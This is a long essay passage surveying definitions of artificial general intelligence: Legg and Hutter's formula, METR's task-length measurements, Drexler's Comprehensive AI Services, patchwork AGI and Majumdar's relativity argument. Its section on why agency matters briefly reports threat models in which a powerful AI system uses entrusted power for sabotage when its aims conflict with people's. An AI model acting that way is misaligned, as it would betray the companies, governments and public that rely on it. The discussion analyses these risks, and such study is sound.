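Legg and Hutter cap the total reward to avoid fixing how far ahead an agent should look. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.95 per turn, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 turns ahead, though some tasks require it.

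The formula has no term for planning, but agents that look ahead score higher. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Whenever the agent is at the bottom, it can rest for a small reward or climb for none. On the turn after a climb, it slides down and collects 16 times the reward for resting on that turn. All rewards halve each turn. An agent that considers only the next reward will always rest, while one that considers the next two rewards will climb and collect more than five times as much over the whole game.

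### How the weights can favour a specialist

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents for expecting simple patterns, so they give simple environments more weight.

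Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, while a more versatile agent earns 0.5 and 1. Their scores are

$$\text{Specialist: } \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{32} \times 0 = 0.25$$

$$\text{Versatile agent: } \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{32} \times 1 \approx 0.16$$

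The specialist scores higher despite being useless in one of the two environments. The versatile agent would have to earn 0.875 in the simple environment to match it.

Unlike this toy case, the full sum covers infinitely many environments, and most specialists score poorly on it. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, which can only play chess. The rules of chess take enough bits to describe that even perfect play adds little to its score. They rank it below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

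The full sum is still biased towards simple environments, though. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Thirty extra bits, less than four characters of typed text, reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion. A simulated museum with lenders, insurers and a budget would need far more bits than that, so running an exhibition well would add practically nothing to an agent's score.

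Legg and Hutter could reply that the weights describe how probable each environment is before the agent has seen anything, not how much we care about it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor altogether. The argument does seem to have a gap, because a preference for simple explanations is a good rule for an agent that has to guess what comes next, but it doesn't imply that we should judge the agent mainly by its performance in simple environments.

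### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of reference machine, in effect a programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant, which mathematicians can often ignore, matters here because it appears in an exponent. A difference of ten bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a thousand.

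In the example with two environments, another language might need 5 bits for the first environment and 2 for the second. The specialist would then score about 0.03 and the versatile agent about 0.27, reversing their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents could depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved a much more pessimistic result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective". An unlucky choice of machine makes even AIXI, the theoretical agent supposed to get the highest possible score, misbehave drastically. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, summarises the problem by saying that for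 any software agent, some choice of machine makes it optimal.

I think this objection shows that the measure isn't objective, but not that it's useless. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid choosing tasks that reflect one culture or species, as human intelligence tests do. But their measure requires choosing a programming language, and that choice affects which tasks count in a way that is harder to see. Someone could still defend a particular language as natural, just as Hendrycks and colleagues defend their ten domains, and then compare agents relative to it.

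The formula also isn't enough to determine whether a given system is AGI. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so testers could only estimate a score by sampling environments, and there is no threshold for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would do especially well, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from our own senses.

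### Goals without inner unity

The formula represents the agent only by its policy. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what produces the actions, which could be a program or a person pressing keys. The museum's company, with its coordinator and replaceable members, would therefore count as one agent as long as it received observations and sent back actions through a single interface. So would the switchboard, but it would do badly wherever one of its programs needed information that another had obtained.

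An engineer could put the answerer in a loop that shows it the history so far, asks what to do next, and carries out the reply. The loop and the model together are a policy, and a good one could get a high score. A library that holds the same knowledge but takes no actions would collect only the rewards that arrive regardless of what anyone does. To score well under the formula, a system therefore has to pursue goals effectively, but the goals don't have to originate inside it. The environment supplies them, much as a curator does.

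This helps to explain how Legg could write the 2007 definition and later co-author DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which leaves autonomy out. An agent in Legg and Hutter's sense can wait for instructions before every task, as long as it then acts on them.

### Definitions in words

Verbal definitions often require more. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as METR quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy but does not mention goals or planning, which are required only indirectly, because a lot of valuable work needs them. Since it refers to "systems" in the plural, a collection of separate systems, each working without supervision in a different trade, seems to fit the wording as well as a single agent does.

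Aguirre gives a stricter definition in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. "Full" AGI autonomously does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. It can plan, learn new skills, manage complex projects and run a company. Aguirre suggests imagining the ten most capable people you know of combined into one. Systems one level below full AGI match experts at most tasks and have "significant but limited autonomy", and systems at the next level down match the average human. Autonomy therefore increases with ability, whereas Morris and colleagues rate the two separately. The answerer, with expert skill and no autonomy, has no obvious place in Aguirre's scheme.

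Aguirre describes full AGI as working "with no needed help or oversight". This wording could avoid the objection that a company could stop a system from being AGI by making a person approve each action. A system that could manage without the approval doesn't *need* it, so requiring it wouldn't affect whether the system counts as AGI. On this reading, autonomy is another ability, and people who define AGI by capability have less reason to exclude it.

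Bennett's standard for AGI is a human scientist. The system must adapt at least as generally as a scientist does, and be able to prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments. Bennett thinks this requires autonomy, motives, an ability to learn about cause and effect, and a balance between exploring and acting on what it already knows.

Bennett counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some further ones. This definition is exact, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If one system can run a chemistry laboratory but can't design a survey, and another can do the reverse, neither counts as more adaptable. Human scientists also differ in what they can't do, so a very useful artificial scientist might not have all the abilities of any one of them.

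The AI researcher Richard Ngo took agency itself apart in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He lists six components:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of actions
- consequentialism, or choosing among those plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or a long time off
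- coherence, or being unified behind the plan one judges best
- flexibility, or adapting the plan when circumstances change

Ngo treats these traits as matters of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. When the answerer writes an exhibition plan, it may well compare several options and choose the one with the best expected result. But it lacks flexibility, because if a lender refuses, it will not find out unless the curator comes back and tells it. The long-running agent has planning, consequentialism and flexibility, but it needs hardly any self-awareness beyond knowing which emails it has sent.

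A definition that just says "agent" leaves all of this open. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the word has no standard meaning and that researchers have used it in different ways since the 1970s. OpenAI emphasises accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasises a model's control over its own processes and use of tools. One long-established type, the reactive agent, follows rules that link each condition to an immediate response and does not plan. Because "agent" does not imply planning, anyone who thinks that AGI has to plan should say so.

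### Why require an agent?

One reason for this view is that real work takes many dependent steps. METR argues that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. It contrasts them with debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Small errors also accumulate. If a project has 100 steps that must all go right, and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time. People complete long projects anyway because they notice mistakes and fix them. A system that could not do this would have limited use as a replacement for a worker, even if each of its answers were excellent.

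But someone else can do the noticing and repairing. With the answerer's help, the curator can put on a superb exhibition, and together they have all the abilities the project needs. Long work requires an agent, but that agent may be the human. This argument is therefore convincing for a definition meant to track automation, such as METR's, which includes complex projects that last months. It gives much less reason to deny that the answerer has general intelligence.

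The other main reason is risk. METR traces the severe risks of AGI to its expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals, including malicious ones. METR also warns that a system given important work by companies, armies or governments could use the resulting power for sabotage if its aims conflict with what people want. Aguirre gives the example of a criminal syndicate whose AGI could hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once. The criminals set the goals in this example, but the scale of the harm depends on the system's ability to act.

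However, some serious risks don't require an agent. METR cites results from 2024 in which raters preferred a model's instructions for making biological or chemical weapons to those of PhD experts 72% of the time. A system that only answers questions could provide instructions like these, and a regulator who looked only for agents would miss it.

The risk argument does show that using one word for both systems that answer questions and long-running agents hides an important difference. DeepMind's separate scale for autonomy would show that difference equally well, but only if people reported the autonomy rating along with the capability rating. Someone who expects the public to hear only the word "AGI" has a practical reason to reserve it for systems that act.

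### How long a task can current systems finish?

The most systematic evidence on the planning clause comes from METR's measurements of task length, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

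METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A horizon of two hours therefore does not mean that the system works alone for two hours.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. The two differ because the time a task takes people is only a loose guide to how hard it is for AI. If it were a perfect guide, GPT-5 would complete every task up to some length and fail all the longer ones, so the two horizons would be the same. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and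 had mixed results on the rest. Many short tasks also contain something it can't do, so its success rate reaches 80% only on much shorter tasks.

METR's curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which is a gentle slope. On this curve GPT-5 would still succeed at one in five tasks that take 12 and a half hours, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. That last figure is an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons, because they would need many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones.

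Even the shape of the curve is open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in ability could change it a lot.

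AI models can complete much longer tasks now than when GPT-5 was released. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

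If Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, and the ratio between its two horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. That estimate may be too high. METR has said that the two horizons follow very similar trends, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that they had begun to diverge after years of moving together. One suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

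Estimates at this end of the scale are very noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The suite that METR (2026) introduced that January had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help.

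The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility that remains untested.

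Taken at face value, these results show that current systems can keep a long task on track, at least in software. A week of debugging is hard to finish without adjusting to the results of earlier attempts, and that adjustment is most of what the planning clause requires. A week of work is still well short of METR's own definition of AGI, which involves a three-month project, about 12 times as long.

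METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, a computer can check the results against clear criteria, and a newcomer can do them without knowing anything about the organisation. By contrast, the long-running agent's exhibition depends on other people and on what the museum already knows about them, and no program can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

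The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the real tasks its employees give models.

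Current systems are much better at carrying out a well-specified project than at deciding which project is worth doing, and Bennett's artificial scientist would have to do both. The gap may be closing. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" for models a year earlier. That rating is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar and still not be worth using.

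## The view that a system of many parts can be the general intelligence

Bennett's standard for AGI is a single artificial scientist. Some researchers instead expect general AI to work like an institution, which divides work among people who could not do one another's jobs. Institutions can run a particle accelerator or bring a drug to market, which no single scientist could do. On this view, the museum's company of agents could be an AGI even though none of its members is one.

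### Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed this view at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services", or CAIS. A service is a task, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, that a system performs for a person or another program. Complex services use simpler ones. For example, a self-driving car relies on separate services for perception and planning.

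No fixed list of services would be general, because someone could always ask for something that isn't on it. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a lender writes to the museum in Georgian, which none of the switchboard's thousand programs can read. Under CAIS, development services would work out what the curator needs, propose a design, train and test a translator, and improve it after the curator has used it. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The ability belongs to the whole pool of services, and no single service needs to have all of it.

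On this view, the model doing a task need not be the part of the system that learns. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, which seems to count against a system that never changes after its release. Drexler separates learning from competence, since we call children intelligent because they learn quickly and experts intelligent because of what they can already do. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, we would still recognise the expert's intelligence. AI developers routinely separate the two, since a released model can stay fixed while they use the experience of many copies to train its successor. Training a successor works well for skills that many clients need, but it is a clumsy way to remember what one lender said last week. For that, the services would need shared records.

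Progress in Drexler's account also doesn't require a central agent. If AI can automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, such as designing chips and searching for better network architectures. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires universal competence. AI could therefore speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. This process would produce agents, among other products, but would not depend on them.

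Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, plans to some extent and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars fit this description, but a translation program doesn't, even if it contains more knowledge of chemistry and human motives than any person has, because it only turns one string of characters into another.

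### "Comprehensive" in place of "general"

In the same talk, Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoided the established term "AGI" because people usually use it to mean an agent. In the 2019 report, he wrote that anyone who thinks an agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example as infeasible.

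Calling a pool of services "comprehensive" is a stipulation, so it can't show that such a pool is possible or that it would work as well as an agent. If single agents turned out to be much better at long investigations, the label would not give the services that skill. The new term is useful mainly because it lets people discuss generality without assuming agency.

Drexler also denies that a pool of services must be a single agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score. A group of such agents may have no score of its own. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and decide by majority vote. The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its preferences are circular. This proves only that a pool need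 not behave as one agent. Drexler accepts that closely coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for research on how to avoid it.

### Would a single agent do better?

The most contested part of the CAIS model is the claim that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that none of these jobs requires every ability. An agent with every ability would still need the equivalent of all the services and a way to coordinate them, and engineers would find it harder to test its parts separately.

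Ngo, who later divided agency into six components, replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. But he expected unified agents to overtake these services, partly because many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It is hard to see how a service that understands ideas could pass that impression to one that writes essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once than to repeat them in every service.

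Ngo also cites as evidence the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of designing the intermediate steps. This method was beating other approaches even on the relatively simple tasks of the time. Ngo accepts that a unified system could have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the rest. Without that requirement, he points out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and CAIS would no longer differ from an ordinary mind.

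Drexler answers that end-to-end training suits a single task, whereas general ability covers many. He asks what reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis. He also thinks a component becomes more robust if developers train it for use in many settings. A driving system trained only on roads may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour could learn from both places and then help the driving system.

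Language models have since weakened this argument, because a model that does the single task of predicting the next word well learns both chemistry and Greek. Developers still connect these models to tools and to one another for difficult jobs. Both sides may be right at different times, since assembled systems could be best at the hardest tasks of the day until a larger single model masters them, while people move on to using assembled systems for harder tasks.

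Drexler reconsidered the model after the release of GPT-4. He thought it fitted reality quite well, although the technology was far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, but did not destroy it. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable group of task-focused ones.

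His concession also matters for the definition of AGI. In the 2019 model, the members of the pool specialise, so only the pool as a whole has the breadth. If one model can play every role, that model already has the breadth, and people who define AGI by breadth can apply the term to it before anyone assembles a team. A team can still add the ability to combine results, keep records and have one agent check another's work.

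### Who chooses and combines the services?

Even a complete set of services needs something to decide which ones to use. Ngo argues that an overseer able to do this for large, unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and the ability to follow a plan for a very long time. That sounds like the kind of agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. A person could do the job instead, but perhaps not for long, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or on the way another AI carries it out. The company might then give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

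Drexler replies that coordination is itself a set of services. One interprets the client's request, another finds suitable providers, and another monitors the results. He suggests representing requests and providers as points in the same mathematical space, so that the system can send each request to the nearest services. The coordinating services may need to know a great deal about the world, as a good translator does. When a decision is important, they would present several options and let people choose. Drexler thinks that strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for this, and that decision makers won't want to give up their power. Human approval also need not cause much delay if AI has already done the analysis, much as drivers follow a navigation app and check only that it isn't sending them down a closed road.

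Suppose one service spends an hour each morning updating the plan for the museum's exhibition and then stops. A second service reads the plan, carries out the next step and also stops. Neither service runs for months, but together they do what the long-running agent does between March and August. By Drexler's own informal test, the pair seems to be an agent, because it has a goal, plans and acts in the world. Dividing the work makes the planning easier to inspect, since the curator can read the plan before the second service acts on it, but the system still plans. CAIS therefore gives a good reason to drop the requirement that AGI be one undivided system, but a much weaker reason to expect that systems capable of long projects will not plan.

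### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that AGI might first appear in a network of agents that are not AGIs themselves. They call this a patchwork AGI. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, and suggest that agents with complementary skills could reach this level by delegating work to one another. They cite CAIS as one precedent, but are particularly interested in a patchwork that nobody sets out to build, which could form as different companies' agents begin to cooperate or trade.

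They give the example of four agents that produce a financial analysis:

1. Agent A, which coordinates the work, asks agent B for data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, a specialist in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

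By assumption, none of the four agents could produce the analysis alone, so only the group has that ability. But the agents differ mainly in their tools. B can search and D can run code, and a developer could put both tools in the harness of one capable model. Tomašev and colleagues say developers might not do this because a harness designed for one field can make an agent worse at others. Still, the example shows only that a group can have an ability its members lack, not that the ability has to be divided this way.

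It helps to separate what the members can do from what their cooperation adds. Let $S_i$ be the set of tasks that agent $i$ can do alone, and $G$ the set that the group can do. The contribution of cooperation is

$$G \setminus \bigcup_i S_i,$$

which is every task that the group can do and no member can do alone. For the museum's switchboard this set is empty, because its programs share nothing. For the company, it includes the exhibition. Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by whether a network routinely solves tasks of this kind across a broad enough range of cognitive domains. The switchboard would fail this test however many specialists it had.

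A network can grow gradually, so there may be no clear moment when it becomes an AGI. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form.

How soon this could happen depends partly on whether agents can communicate. Shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, give them standard ways to use tools and exchange work. Without such standards, specialist agents remain isolated. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills. A better coordinator could also suddenly make the network more capable by making better use of the skills it already has. The network might not even need a central coordinator if agents can find one another and buy the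 skills they lack.

The network will also stay sparse if businesses find it expensive to connect agents and hand work to them. Electricity and information technology similarly spread slowly because companies had to reorganise first, and measured productivity fell before it rose. If common standards remove most of the cost, the network could grow very quickly.

Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to survive because the best general models are too expensive for most tasks. Suppose a job costs \$10 with a general model and \$2 with a specialist. Delegating to the specialist saves money if finding it, instructing it and checking its work cost less than \$8. If the general model's price falls to \$3, those costs have to be below \$1. A patchwork therefore becomes more likely when delegation gets cheaper and less likely when general models do. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists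 may still be slightly cheaper, but a slight saving would justify delegation only if delegating cost almost nothing.

Progress in individual models also weakens the prediction that a patchwork will come first. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks that take people more than three hours. The best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, so one of them might reach a given standard for AGI before any patchwork does. This doesn't affect the separate claim that a patchwork would count as AGI if it reached the standard.

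The network may also include people. This could make the idea trivial, because any group with enough skilled humans can do what humans do. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the group a patchwork AGI, "in a weaker sense", if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. A curator who uses the answerer's advice to run an exhibition would not qualify, because the human is in charge. Whether the company qualifies is less clear, because its aim comes from the curator. It does if the curator is a customer, but perhaps not if the curator is a member of the group.

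### The mathematical case against a single model

The argument from prices would be much weaker if general models became cheap enough. In *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, a position paper for a machine learning conference, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a single model has a deeper disadvantage, which they call the "Average Trap". A model that learns many different tasks has to find one setting of its parameters that does reasonably well on all of them, and this may not be the best setting for any.

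A model might have one adjustable number, $\theta$, and an error of $\theta^2$ on one task and $(\theta - 1)^2$ on another. The best compromise is $\theta = 0.5$, which gives an error of 0.25 on each task. Two specialist models, one with $\theta = 0$ and the other with $\theta = 1$, would each have zero error on their own task.

A model with two adjustable numbers could avoid the compromise by using one for each task. Liao and colleagues assume in their proof that every task has its own isolated best setting and that these settings differ. Large networks often have many equally good settings for a task, and some of these may be good for other tasks too. Elsewhere in the argument, they also assume that the model is large enough to fit all of its training data, which leaves little need for compromise on that data.

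Their second argument concerns how many examples a system needs. Suppose a problem has $D$ dimensions, or independent ways in which its inputs can vary, and $K$ specialists can divide it into parts with at most $d$ dimensions each. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, the numbers of examples needed are roughly

$$N_{\text{single}} \propto \varepsilon^{-D}, \qquad N_{\text{specialists}} \propto \left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

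With $D = 20$, $d = 5$, $K = 10$ and an error of 0.1, the single model needs $10^{20}$ examples and the specialists need $10^{10}$, ignoring constant factors.

The difference is enormous, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The specialists start with the problem correctly divided, and each receives only the dimensions that matter for its part, while the single model starts with no information about the structure. If it learned that structure during training, it would lose much of its disadvantage. The calculation is good evidence that knowing how a problem divides helps, but weaker evidence that separate agents are the best way to use that knowledge.

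Dividing the work also introduces a new source of error, because a router has to send each task to the right specialist. For a router that is itself a neural network, Liao and colleagues' estimate of the error rate grows with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of specialists, so four times as many specialists would double it. Routing mistakes also become more serious as specialists become narrower. Liao and colleagues conclude that the total error first falls and then rises as the number of agents grows. However, in their formula the specialists' combined error also increases with $K$ if all else stays the same, so adding agents helps only if it makes the hardest remaining part simpler. That is plausible for the financial analysis, but not for an essay that depends on one overall impression.

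A single model can also contain many specialized sub-networks. In a design called a mixture of experts, the model sends each input to a few of them. Liao and colleagues distinguish this from a system of agents, whose agents have their own parameters, can work through several steps and can use outside tools. Despite these differences, the sub-networks make it harder to claim that only a system of agents has parts.

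Liao and colleagues concede that systems of many agents often fail and that adding agents can make things worse. They blame poor design, and say that most current frameworks are fixed sequences of steps mistaken for agentic AI. Blaming the design could excuse almost any bad result, but they also offer some advice that others can test, such as placing a reviewer after a long chain of steps so that early mistakes don't reach an important decision.

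### Individualism in definitions of AGI

If a group can be generally intelligent, researchers who look only at single models may miss it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise this focus as individualism, and distinguish two forms. Ontological individualism is the view that intelligence is a property of individual people or systems. Methodological individualism is the practice of measuring them while they work alone. Both are familiar from psychology, where intelligence tests compare one person with another, and most AI benchmarks compare single models in the same way.

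Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues and François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, as examples. Their exceptions include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also attributes intelligence to firms, academic communities and humanity as a whole, and uses this idea in defining superintelligence.

This is a fair criticism of how researchers test AI, but less so of how they define AGI. The DeepMind framework is based on capabilities rather than processes, so the museum's company could qualify under it, just as it counts as one agent under Legg and Hutter's formula. Many capability-based definitions already allow a patchwork, even if they were written with a single model in mind.

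The methodological criticism applies even to a single model. A system that gives excellent advice on insurance may do badly when a lender bluffs about another museum's offer, and this won't show up in a test without other participants. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise the possibility that more social tests might also reduce unexpected harms after release.

If a group counts as a single system, we must also decide which humans to compare it with. Morris and colleagues' comparison with individual skilled adults seems lenient for a thousand cooperating agents, which are more naturally compared with an organisation. But the usual definition of AGI is already partly collective, since it requires the range of abilities found across humanity but only an individual's level of skill at each. A patchwork of systems can therefore meet it by matching one accountant at accounting and one lawyer at law,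 and still be worse than an ordinary firm at a project that needs both.

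## The view that no single definition of AGI will do

Whether a team of agents is AGI can depend on whether we compare it with individuals or with a firm. Some researchers think that every judgment about AGI depends on a choice like this, and that no choice is right for every purpose.

### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

The most formal version of this view comes from Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar treats AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution that says how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory, time and tools. To be AGI relative to these, an agent has to satisfy nine axioms. The first is breadth:

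$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the distribution $\mu$, $\Pi$ is the score of agent $A$ on that task within the budget $B$, $\theta$ is the pass mark, and $\delta$ is the share of tasks the agent may fail. Unlike the simple formula for level and breadth, which weighted every task equally, this one gives more weight to common tasks.

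The weights given to different tasks can change whether a system qualifies as AGI. Suppose a system passes 99% of insurance questions but only 60% of loan negotiations, and the definition allows a 10% failure rate. The system qualifies for a broker whose work is nine-tenths insurance and one-tenth loans, because it passes about 95% of the time, but not for a museum that needs equal amounts of both, where it passes about 80% of the time. The budget matters too. Astra, for example, got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses.

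Another axiom, compositionality, makes the integration clause more precise. An agent that can do two tasks separately must usually be able to combine them with only a moderate increase in resources. The museum's switchboard could satisfy the breadth axiom but fail this one. The other seven axioms require an agent to learn within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, cope with small changes, pursue goals it is given, gain from using tools, estimate its own chances of success and respect constraints.

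Majumdar proves that an agent can be AGI relative to one distribution and not relative to another. The proof compares a distribution that contains only a task the agent passes with one that contains only a task it fails. By the breadth axiom alone, a pocket calculator would count as general if the distribution contained only sums. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that an agent can be AGI relative to one *reasonable* distribution and not another. A car's speed is also relative, but this causes no trouble because everybody measures it against the road.

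In a second theorem, Majumdar shows that if an agent fails at least one task, changing the distribution of tasks can make it fail the breadth axiom. Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change is enough, but the proof requires a change larger than $\delta$. Suppose the axiom tolerates 10% failures and the agent fails 2% of the time. More than 8% of the distribution would have to move from tasks it passes to tasks it fails before it failed the axiom. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for an agent already at the limit of tolerated failures.

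Majumdar applies Rice's theorem, which limits what one program can determine about the behaviour of all others, and concludes that no program can always decide correctly, from an agent's description, whether that agent is AGI. A self-improving system therefore couldn't have an infallible test for every possible successor, but it could gather good evidence about a particular one, as human testers do. If a tester draws 1,000 tasks at random from a fixed distribution and the agent passes 900, its true success rate is probably within about two percentage points of 90%. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, the tester could in principle run them all.

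Majumdar concludes that an unqualified claim to have built AGI is undefined rather than false. This is a fair complaint about Jensen Huang's announcement, which came without a definition. It applies much less to Hendrycks and colleagues, who specify ten domains and give each a weight.

### Fast adaptation as the aim

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the word "general" itself. They argue that people are specialists whom evolution has adapted to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player of all time. He is much better than other people, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily, so by their standard humans in general are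 bad at chess.

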